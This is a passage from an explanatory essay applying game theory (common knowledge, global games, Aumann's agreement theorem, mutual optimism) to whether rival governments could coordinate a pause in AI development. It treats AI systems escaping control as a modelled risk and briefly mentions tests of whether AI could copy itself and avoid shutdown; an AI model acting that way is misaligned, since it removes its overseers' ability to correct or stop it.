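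The result is fairly robust within such games. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that it still holds with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Binmore and Samuelson found that players do not carry on long exchanges if sending messages or attending to them lowers their payoffs.

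### Nearly common knowledge

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found a weaker condition than common knowledge that still supports coordination. A fact is common *p*-belief when each person gives it a probability of *p* or more, each is at least that confident that everyone does so, and so on without end. This requires every level of belief, as common knowledge does, but not certainty at any level. When *p* is close enough to 1, players can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

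Here too, we can look for a particular kind of event instead of checking the levels one by one. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, calls an event *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. If such an event also makes everyone at least *p* sure of some fact, then that fact is common *p*-belief whenever the event happens.

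Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game with a loudspeaker instead of computers. It announces good conditions and stays silent in bad ones, and each player independently has a 99 per cent chance of hearing an announcement. Anyone who hears it knows that conditions are good and is 99 per cent sure that the other player heard it too. When both have heard it, good conditions are therefore common 0.99-belief. If Bob is bold whenever he hears it, Alice expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 by being bold when she hears it, and the same goes for Bob. If both do this, they succeed together about 98 per cent of the time when conditions are good.

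If the computers are used again and each message has the same 99 per cent chance of arriving, a player whose last message has gone unanswered is only 49.75 per cent sure that it arrived. Being bold is worth at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51, so neither player is ever bold. Morris analyses an example with the same structure and shows that it never produces common *p*-belief for any *p* of one-half or more.

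The confirmations prevent the players from coordinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Monderer and Samet's result that the players can coordinate if there are no replies. Alice sends one message, is 99 per cent sure that Bob received it, and learns nothing from his silence because she expects no answer. The players can also agree on a longer exchange with a definite last message, but this succeeds only if every message arrives, since anyone still waiting for an expected answer will play safe. In good conditions, a plan with one message succeeds 99 per cent of the time, one with ten about 90 per cent, and one with a hundred about 37 per cent.

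Alternatively, the players could settle on a plan beforehand and refuse to reconsider it. Suppose each commits to being bold on learning that conditions are good, whatever happens to later messages. Only Alice would have a reason to break this commitment, and only when her first message goes unanswered, which happens in about one game in a hundred. Averaged over all games, she would gain only about 0.005 by making an exception then. Monderer and Samet's analysis allows for players who overlook gains this small when they choose a plan. But if Alice reconsiders when she sees her screen, she can gain 0.51 by playing safe, and once Bob expects that, the plan unravels as before.

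Common *p*-belief requires each person, at every level, to be sure enough that *everyone* has the required belief. Someone can be 60 per cent sure of each of two things but much less sure that both are true. Morris constructs cases in which every chain of beliefs about a fact, of the form "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann thinks", almost always holds with high probability at each step. Yet the fact is never common *p*-belief, even for *p* only slightly above one-half.

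### Does anyone ever have common knowledge?

Rubinstein found his result hard to believe. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He cites several experiments on similar games in which people often chose the bold action after only a few messages. He doubts that a failure to think the problem through fully explains their choices. A general could follow every step of the argument and still reason that any sensible person who had received three messages would attack.

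Lederman attributes both paradoxes to the assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are rational. In his version of the game with 10 per cent losses, suppose that Bob has received one message. He thinks it 60 per cent likely that Alice will be bold as soon as she knows that conditions are good, even against the odds. Otherwise she will be bold only if his answer reached her. This makes her about 79 per cent likely to be bold, which is enough for him to be bold too. Even if both players are rational and each is certain that the other is, they can still coordinate after a few messages, provided that they are not certain of each other's certainty.

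A general who suspects the other of recklessness expects him to attack, which is what both want. The same suspicion could do harm between rivals in AI, because a government would then expect its rival to race.

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, goes further and argues that people probably never have common knowledge, or any approximation of it. He bases this on the toy sailboat and the chain of small doubts about how tall its mast looks to the other contestant. The chain would arise even if both contestants reasoned perfectly and knew their own minds completely, because neither can see exactly what the other sees. He does not object to common knowledge for having infinitely many levels, since a person can know infinitely many things. For example, he knows for every number *n* above zero that there are not exactly *n* unicorns.

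The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several replies. Immerman says that people often know of gaps in the possibilities. If the contestants knew that somebody had stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain of doubts could not pass through those heights. Thomason argues that we have to look at how people come to hold attitudes in common as they deliberate. Paternotte links ordinary common knowledge to common *p*-belief and finds that a limited number of messages is then enough for people to coordinate, although this result is less robust in larger groups.

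Immerman's reply works better for plain facts, such as whether a president gave a speech, than for matters of degree, such as how alarming a test of an AI system looked to the other side's experts. Everyone in this debate agrees that people coordinate. If Lederman is right, they do it without common knowledge, and two governments would not need it to hold back on AI either, though they would still need enough confidence in each other.

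### Private confirmations and public acts

Diplomatic messages are seldom lost in transit. A message is more likely to fail because it never reaches the decision-makers, or because they disbelieve or misread it. Each confirmation can fail in the same ways.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a government that put the danger at 15 per cent would pause only if it was about 63 per cent sure that its rival would too. Suppose that only Washington can tell whether the danger is 5 or 15 per cent, and that it reports the higher figure through an open-ended exchange like the one between Alice and Bob. A government still waiting for an answer is less than 50 per cent sure that its last message got through, so both governments race. If the higher figure were 30 per cent, each would need to be only about 26 per cent sure that the other would pause, and private confirmations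 could be enough.

A single act that both governments witness together avoids the problem. If the two leaders read out a joint statement side by side, each can see that the other has heard it, and neither has to wait for an answer. This gives them the 99 per cent confidence of the loudspeaker example about what each has heard, but it doesn't show that either leader means what the statement says.

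The Stanford Encyclopedia's remedy for the electronic mail game is a conversation face to face or by telephone. Two leaders talking alone in a room can make a fact common knowledge between them as well as they could on television. If they have to rely on written messages, a short exchange with an agreed end is better than an open-ended series of confirmations. In a private channel for reporting AI incidents, for example, both sides could agree in advance which message is the last, so that neither would read anything into the silence after it.

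## What happens when each side has its own uncertain evidence of danger?

Each government would judge the danger of AI from its own tests, scientists and intelligence reports, and their estimates would seldom match exactly. Game theorists study this with global games, coordination games in which each player gets a private, slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. Their main finding is that even tiny errors in these signals can leave a stag hunt with only one outcome, which may be the worse one.

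### How small errors remove an outcome

The outcome that survives depends on risk dominance. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant action is the better one when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Each stag hunter needs to be 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag, so hunting hares is risk-dominant, although both would rather share a stag. The game-show contestants need only a 1/11 chance that the other will press the button, so pressing it is risk-dominant.

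Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the proof with an investment whose quality is θ:

| | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
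| **Alice stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, investing is better if θ is above 1, and staying out is better if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, and investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 0.5. If θ were common knowledge, the players could both invest or both stay out anywhere in that range.

Now suppose that each player sees θ with a private error of standard deviation 0.1, and that beforehand every value of θ seemed equally likely. If Alice's signal is below 0, she stays out, because she expects to lose money even if Bob invests. If her signal is 0.05, she would gain 0.05 on average if Bob were sure to invest. But there is a 36 per cent chance that his signal is below 0, in which case he stays out. Her expected payoff is therefore at best 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, so she stays out.

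The same reasoning rules out investing on any signal below about 0.15. Alice then knows that Bob will stay out if his signal is below 0.15, so she will stay out if hers is below about 0.25. The next two rounds raise the limit to 0.31 and 0.36, and later rounds bring it closer to 0.5. It goes no higher because a player whose signal is exactly at the limit thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, and at 0.5 an even chance that the other will invest is enough to justify investing.

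A second chain starts from the highest signals. Players with signals above 1 invest, so those above 0.85 do too, then those above 0.75, and so on down to 0.5. The two chains meet there, and the only strategy left is to invest on signals above 0.5 and stay out on signals below it. Both players would do better to invest together at any θ above 0, but they don't when θ is between 0 and 0.5. Smaller signal errors make the steps shorter, but the chains still meet at 0.5.

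Players do not need to work through all this reasoning. Morris and Shin point out that a player would make the same choice by assuming that the other is equally likely to take either action.

### Private estimates of the danger from AI

In the earlier worked example, *p* is the chance that the winner's AI escapes control, *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the harm of catastrophe. A government should pause only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). With *D* at nine times *W*, both governments prefer a joint pause once *p* is above 10 per cent. Pausing is risk-dominant only when the required probability that the rival will pause falls below one-half, which happens when *p* exceeds 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*), or about 18 per cent.

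Suppose each government estimates *p* with a small private error. A government races if its estimate is below 10 per cent. If its estimate is just above 10 per cent, it would pause only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 10 per cent, so the government races. This raises the threshold below which everyone races, and the argument repeats. If everyone below 12 per cent races, a government at 12 per cent can be at most 50 per cent sure that its rival will pause, but it needs to be 81 per cent sure to pause itself. The threshold keeps rising until it reaches 18 per cent.

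Two governments that both put the danger at 15 per cent will therefore race, though they could have paused if that figure had been common knowledge. Even if neither estimate can be wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, each government knows only that its rival's estimate is at least 14.8 per cent. A rival at 14.8 per cent could not rule out that the first government's estimate was 14.6, and twenty-five of these 0.2-point steps lead from 15 per cent down to 10.

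The range in which this happens depends on how bad catastrophe would be. It runs from 50 to 67 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and from 1 to 2 per cent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

Above 18 per cent, both governments can pause, but the model does not imply that they will. If the rival is certain to race, racing is better than pausing by (1 − *p*)*W*. So unless doom is certain, there is no point at which pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The second chain of elimination therefore cannot start, and two governments that always race, however alarming their evidence, are each making the best reply to the other.

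This changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, because joining a race then adds to the danger. Suppose both AIs are equally likely to escape, independently of each other. Once *p* is above *W*/*D*, or 11 per cent, pausing is better even if the rival is certain to race, and the two chains meet at about 10.5 per cent. If the loser's AI is half as likely to escape as the winner's, pausing is always better above 22 per cent, and the chains meet at about 13 per cent. A government that believes the loser's AI is also dangerous would have much less to fear from small differences in evidence. Pausing is also the best choice whatever the rival does in the Safe Harmony world of Roussel and colleagues.

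Rivals who can watch and respond to each other may also have to hold back when the danger is high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety rises steadily, and the further the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and safety. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. At intermediate risk, "pacing", in which firms slow down to let safety catch up, is also an equilibrium. At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not. A firm can then stop on its own and count on its rival to slow down, because the rival would also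 lose everything in a disaster.

Pacing works less well if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that breaks the pace can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. But both firms in this model know how large the risk is, so the model does not show whether they would keep pacing if they privately disagreed about the danger.

### Adding public evidence

If both governments see the same evidence together, a pause at 15 per cent may become possible again. Morris and Shin add a public report on θ, with its own error, to the investment game. The more accurate the report is, the more accurate the private evidence must be to guarantee a single outcome. By their formula, if the report's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private errors must have a standard deviation below about 0.035. If the report's error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit for the private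 errors falls to about 0.00035.

A public report can have a large influence even when it leaves only one outcome. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for the report and 0.03 for the private signals. Each player should then give the report only about 8 per cent of the weight when estimating θ. Yet if the report puts θ at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimate at which players start to invest rises from 0.5 to 0.72. A player whose own signal is much better than the report expects the other's signal to be closer to the report, and so worse than her own. Similarly, a reassuring public report on AI could lead a government with alarming private evidence to race, because it would expect its rival to be less alarmed.

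*Public information and the concern for coordination*, by Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, extends a game that Morris and Shin used in 2002 to study this extra weight. Each player sees a public signal and a private signal of the truth, then tries to choose a number close to both the truth and the other players' choices. If the signals are equally accurate, a player who cared only about the truth would weight them equally. Players who care equally about both aims give the public signal two-thirds of the weight. When the public signal is wrong, it therefore pulls all their choices in the same direction. Making it slightly more accurate can even leave their choices further from the truth on average, but only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of the private signals.

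The governments could instead tell each other their private estimates. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly change the payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, Morris and Shin show that players can report their signals truthfully and coordinate on the better outcome if neither gains from misleading the other. In the AI example, a government gains (1 − *p*)*W* if it races and its rival pauses, so it has a reason to say it is frightened whether or not it is. Some useful information might still get through, but neither side could assume that the other's estimate was truthful.

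### How much depends on remote beliefs

The chains of elimination start from cases that both players may know to be false. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show how much the outcome depends on those cases. They return to the electronic mail game, with the investment payoffs and a 50% chance that each message is lost. The true quality is 0.4, and Alice's computer sends a message reporting this. Bob initially thought 0.4 and −0.4 equally likely, and no message would be sent if the quality were −0.4. Staying out is then the only choice that survives elimination, however many messages arrive.

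Now let the other possibility be 1.2, at which anyone would invest. If Bob hears nothing, he is two-thirds sure that the quality is 1.2 and that Alice will invest, so he invests. If Alice's message goes unanswered, she is two-thirds sure that Bob heard nothing and will invest. Her expected payoff from investing is at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, so she invests too. The same reasoning leads each player to invest after any number of further messages. After twenty messages, the players in both versions share many levels of belief that the quality is 0.4, but they invest in this version and stay out in the earlier one.

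Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general, provided that each action would, in some conceivable case, be best whatever the others do. For any action that survives repeated elimination, some change in beliefs that is slight, or that affects only very remote levels, makes it the sole survivor. An analyst who knew the first hundred levels of two governments' beliefs could still be unable to tell which of two outcomes to expect. Their *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to repeated play.

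Penta (2013) objects that the condition is often too demanding, because it drops every assumption the players share about payoffs. In the AI example, if both governments take it for granted that racing is the best reply to racing, no change in remote beliefs can make pausing the only action that survives.

The result also depends on how likely the other case seemed at the start. Investing became the only choice in the second version because Bob had given a quality of 1.2 a 50 per cent chance. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the other case must have been unlikely from the start, as in work by Kajii and Morris, remote doubts can still single out the risk-dominant action but not the other one. They reply that in many real situations the players had no such starting point and have only their current beliefs. That seems true of two governments, so private evidence could lead to the race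 between 10 and 18 per cent, but wouldn't have to.

Adding more players or options makes prediction even harder. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that many such games still have a single outcome as the errors shrink toward zero, but that outcome can depend on exactly how the errors are distributed.

### Laboratory tests

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), compared public and private information in a game based on Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency crises, in which selling a currency pays off only if enough traders do it. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 students each, held in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Players chose between a safe option that paid either 20 or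 50 points and a risky one that paid *Y*, a number between 10 and 90, if enough players chose it. In most sessions, the risky option paid only if at least ten of the 15 chose it when *Y* was 40, or at least five when *Y* was 60. In public sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in private ones each player saw her own number within 10 of it.

Most players took the risk above some threshold and played safe below it. The table gives the average thresholds for those sessions, excluding players who had taken part before. The efficient threshold is the one that would earn players the most.

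| Safe payoff | Efficient threshold | Predicted with private information | Observed with private information | Observed with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

Public information made players somewhat more willing to take the risk, as one would expect if it helps them coordinate. But the difference was small, and when the safe payoff was 50, even players with private information took far more risk than the theory predicts. Public information did not make behaviour erratic, though in theory it allows more than one outcome. Heinemann and colleagues found that choices under public information fitted quite well with a simple rule of acting as if each other player had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. They arrived at this rule after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. In the AI example, a government that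 gave its rival a two-thirds chance of pausing would itself pause once the danger passed about 14 per cent, instead of 18.

Heinemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which players settled on the risk-dominant action under both kinds of information. The experiment had only five possible states, perhaps too few to reveal a subtle difference.

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the accuracy of private signals among pairs of students in New York. Each pair played 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 and normally paid off only if both players chose it, so the efficient threshold was 18 and the risk-dominant threshold was 36.

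| Standard deviation of private error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 0 | more than one possible | 22.1 |

Players with the most accurate signals moved towards the efficient threshold, although in theory more accurate signals should have pushed them towards the risk-dominant one. When Szkup and Trevino asked players in further sessions what they expected of their partners, those with accurate signals were too optimistic and those with poor signals too pessimistic. These results suggest that better private evidence could make rivals who cannot share it more willing to risk cooperating. Practice with the same partner does not seem to explain the result, because players with accurate signals were similarly bold when they changed partners every round. But they could still learn from repeated rounds, whereas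 two governments might face the decision only once.

People do not always give public information the extra weight that theory predicts. *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) found that people relied too heavily on their private information when their payoffs depended on someone else's choice, but not when they were deciding alone. However, Fehr and Heinemann report an experiment in which public signals drew players away from the risk-dominant action even though the signals had no bearing on the payoffs, which suggests that such signals can help people coordinate.

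Seeing the same number may not give people common knowledge of what it means. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, had participants play 300 rounds of an investment game in which both players saw the payoffs on their screens. They argue that people perceive even a plainly displayed number imprecisely, and more so when they are used to numbers that vary widely. As they predicted, players coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range. In a second experiment, participants still made mistakes when playing against a computer whose strategy they knew. From those mistakes, Frydman and Nunnari estimate that imprecise perception caused about half of the randomness in players' choices in the first experiment.

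If they are right, public information is partly private by the time people use it, which may be why it made so little difference to the players in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Frydman and Nunnari expect such errors to be larger outside the laboratory, where situations are more complex. Two governments reading the same test results on an AI system could therefore still reach different estimates of the danger, and each would have to guess the other's.

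## Can rivals who share their estimates still disagree about the danger?

In theory, two governments that honestly share their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and keep revising them in response to each other's, should end up with the same estimate. This follows from Aumann's theorem that "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree", which he formalized common knowledge to prove. Two people have the same priors if they began with the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must then be equal.

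### Why the estimates must match

Aumann illustrates the theorem with four equally likely states. To apply his example to AI, suppose an AI system escapes control in states 1 and 4 but not in states 2 and 3. Washington's tests show only whether the state is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). Beijing's tests show only whether the state is 4.

| State | Does the AI escape? | Washington's estimate | Beijing's estimate |
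|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Washington's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Beijing's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Because these cells overlap, they merge into a single block of all four states, and an estimate is common knowledge only if it is the same throughout that block. The AI escapes in half of the four states. Washington's estimate is the same in both of its cells, so it must equal the probability for the whole block, 1/2. If Beijing's estimate were the same in both of its cells, it would also have to be 1/2, because those cells cover the same four states. The same reasoning proves the general case. If two estimates are each constant across a block, both must equal the probability for the whole block, so they must equal each other.

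Beijing's estimate varies with the state, so it is not common knowledge, and the governments can disagree. They can disagree even when they know each other's estimates, as they do in state 1. There, Washington can work out that Beijing's estimate is 1/3, and Beijing knows that Washington's is 1/2. Beijing's estimate is still not common knowledge, because Beijing cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Washington could not rule out state 4, in which Beijing would be certain of disaster.

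### Talking until the estimates meet

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two such people take turns announcing their current probabilities, the exchange must eventually end in agreement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates this result. The original proof covers any finite number of states.

In state 1, Washington first announces 1/2. Beijing learns nothing from this, because Washington would have announced 1/2 in any state. Beijing then announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Washington would now know it and drop its estimate to zero. Washington instead repeats 1/2, so Beijing rules out state 3 and raises its own estimate to 1/2.

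People who share their estimates can come to agree on one more extreme than any of them held before. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90 per cent towards heads or 90 per cent towards tails. Somebody flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. After they tell each other their estimates, both are about 94 per cent sure, because they may have seen different flips. Two worried governments might likewise become more worried when they learn of each other's fears, if their evidence was at least partly independent.

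They can also agree and still miss something that their combined evidence would reveal. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that the numbers match. Each says one in six, whatever she rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If both rolled a six and one named her number, the other would know that they match. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

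An estimate alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people who at first consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail, the other a head and three tails, and they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. They would have given the same estimates if each had seen only one toss, the first a head and the second a tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably give more weight to her own, and they could need to exchange estimates several more times before they agree.

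### How much talk is enough?

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This limit is the same however much evidence they hold. They need at most 64 messages to come within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75 per cent, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with a probability of 90 per cent. Aaronson had expected to find instead that honest people disagree because agreement would take too long.

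The proof tracks the average square of their estimates across all the states they started with. This average rises as they learn, but it cannot exceed 1. Each message sent while their estimates are still too far apart raises it by more than δε², so they can send at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

Aaronson assumes that both people are honest, share a prior and reason perfectly. He designed a procedure that would let people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but it takes so many steps that he calls it impractical. In his example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90. Under his assumptions, Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, because she should expect him to treat her figure as a summary of everything she knows. Aaronson observes that real adversaries do not generally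 enter an argument expecting to convince or be convinced.

### Why governments might never agree

The common prior is the most disputed assumption. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson defends a similar view by asking what made two people's priors differ. If their schooling did, they had the same prior before they went to school, and they differ only in experience. Stephen Morris argues in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that if common priors make public disagreement impossible, the fact that people do disagree in public is a strong argument against common priors. Even if Aaronson is right that the differences come from experience, two governments cannot pass on a century of national experience in a round of talks.

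Rivals with different priors can disagree more after seeing the same test result. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that an AI system would escape control at 5 per cent, and Washington puts it at 20 per cent. They watch a test together and see a result that is four times as likely from a system that would escape as from one that would not. Beijing's estimate rises to about 17 per cent and Washington's to 50 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 15 points to about 33, although both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

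Aumann also thought that people who respect each other might disagree because each suspects the other of faulty reasoning. He had in mind systematic biases like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. In private conversation, Tversky had also suggested that people may ignore information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. A government that thinks its rival's scientists are alarmist, or afraid to report bad news, will discount their figures.

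Rivals must also trust each other's estimates. The people in Aumann's model make their estimates common knowledge by telling each other and believing what they hear. If Washington would have repeated 1/2 regardless of what it had learned, its second announcement would have given Beijing no information, and Beijing would have stayed at 1/3. Governments have a motive to mislead, because a rival that pauses is easier to beat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

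Officials may also mean different things by a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. A person might put her confidence in rolling a star at one in six, counting only the face she is sure of, but say four in six if asked whether a star could come up. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind, so a single probability is not always the best way to express it. Two governments with identical evidence could report very different figures if one counts only the dangers it has established and the other counts every danger it cannot rule out.

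### Can confidence on both sides cause a war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, a condition now called mutual optimism. If both expect to do well by fighting, there may be no settlement that both would accept.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that rational leaders could not go to war out of mutual optimism. They compare war to a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die privately and the higher number wins. They play only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4, since three numbers are lower and only two are higher. But Bob, reasoning the same way, would agree only with a 4 or more, so she could at best tie. Both therefore refuse with a 4. They then refuse with a 5 too, because it could only tie with another 5 or lose to a 6. Two players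 with sixes would always tie and still pay the fee, so nobody ever plays.

Their theorem covers any crisis in which the two sides have a common prior, war is a public event, and either side can choose a settlement instead. The proof resembles Aumann's. The two sides' chances of winning, averaged over all the states in which war would break out, add up to 1, as do their shares under a settlement. Both suffer losses from fighting, so they cannot both expect to do better by fighting than by settling. The result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if they have different priors.

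Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that no state can choose peace alone, because the other side has to accept the terms. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning and would suffer losses from war equal to a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth a quarter of the prize to each. If the settlement gives one side a fifth, that side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the other side can impose the settlement anyway.

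Slantchev and Tarar explain war as the result of a defender's gamble on a low offer. Suppose a challenger demands a larger share of some territory worth 1. It would win a war with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The defender does not know which type it faces. Offering 0.65 would satisfy either type and leave the defender 0.35. Offering 0.15 would satisfy only a weak challenger, leaving the defender 0.85 if the challenger accepts and a war worth 0.15 to the defender if it refuses. If the defender thinks the two types equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 to it on average, which is more than 0.35, so it makes the low offer and ends up at war if the challenger is strong.

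Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of example. Once the challenger refuses, the defender knows the challenger is strong and would rather offer more, but the rules of the game don't allow it. They argue that a call on a hotline would prevent the war. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the defender could always put off the fighting by reopening talks, it would never concede anything. They add that when there are more than two possible levels of strength, a defender might still be hopeful after a refusal and make another offer that is too low.

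The two sides also mean different things by optimism. For Fey and Ramsay, both states must still prefer war to a settlement when the war starts. Slantchev and Tarar call the defender optimistic whenever it is confident enough to make the low offer. With these numbers, it makes that offer unless it is more than about 71 per cent sure that the challenger is strong. A defender that was 70 per cent sure would therefore count as optimistic, even though it would think it had only a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. Still, their example shows that private information can lead rational states to fight a war that both would have avoided if they had known each other's strength.

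Their most useful point for AI is about bluffing. In the dice game, agreeing to play is a sincere sign of a high number, because a player with a low number gains nothing by pretending. In a crisis, a weak state may act ready to fight in the hope of better terms, so its rival learns less from its behaviour. A government that says it expects to win an AI race could be bluffing in the same way. Unlike a player in the dice game, it could also start without its rival's consent. But a race may last for years, leaving more time for new offers than the eve of a war does.

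### Forecasters who did not converge

People with much less reason to mislead each other have also failed to agree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists in the subject. Both groups read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

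| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 250 times the sceptics' median to about 167 times, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90 per cent likely by 2100. But the sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. These starting points look a lot like different priors.

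The participants did not expect evidence to settle the matter soon. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so they did treat other people's beliefs as evidence when those people were on their own side. The two groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent.

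The project recruited people who disagreed strongly, so it shows how persistent such disagreement can be, but not how common it is. Researchers who test their rival theories together report more changes in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done so. About 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

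AI has since progressed faster than the sceptics expected. According to the You On AI Field Guide, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's larger 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI test results that later occurred. The concerned side also underestimated progress, and these errors do not by themselves show who is right about the danger.

### Agreeing on enough

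Rivals can hold back without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. In the earlier worked example, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government prefers a joint pause to racing alone once it puts the danger above 10 per cent. After the test they watched together, Beijing put the danger at 17 per cent and Washington put it at 50. Both estimates are above 10 per cent, so both governments want the pause even if they never resolve their disagreement.

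The governments need common knowledge that both put the danger at 10 per cent or more. Without it, a government at 15 per cent may race because it fears that its rival is below 10 per cent, or that the rival believes this of it. Common knowledge rules out these fears and any further ones built on them, so each government can sensibly pause if it expects the other to. Neither has to know the other's exact estimate. If it was common knowledge before the test that both governments put the danger at 2.7 per cent or more and would read the result in the same way, then it is common knowledge afterwards that both put it at 10 per cent or more.

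Even with a common prior, two governments can have different estimates while it is common knowledge that both are at or above a given line. In Aumann's four states, for example, it is common knowledge before any announcement that both estimates are at least 1/3, although they differ. By the earlier averaging argument, a common prior rules out common knowledge that one government's estimate is above the line and the other's is below it. Governments with different priors could have that common knowledge, and honest talk might not bring them to agree.

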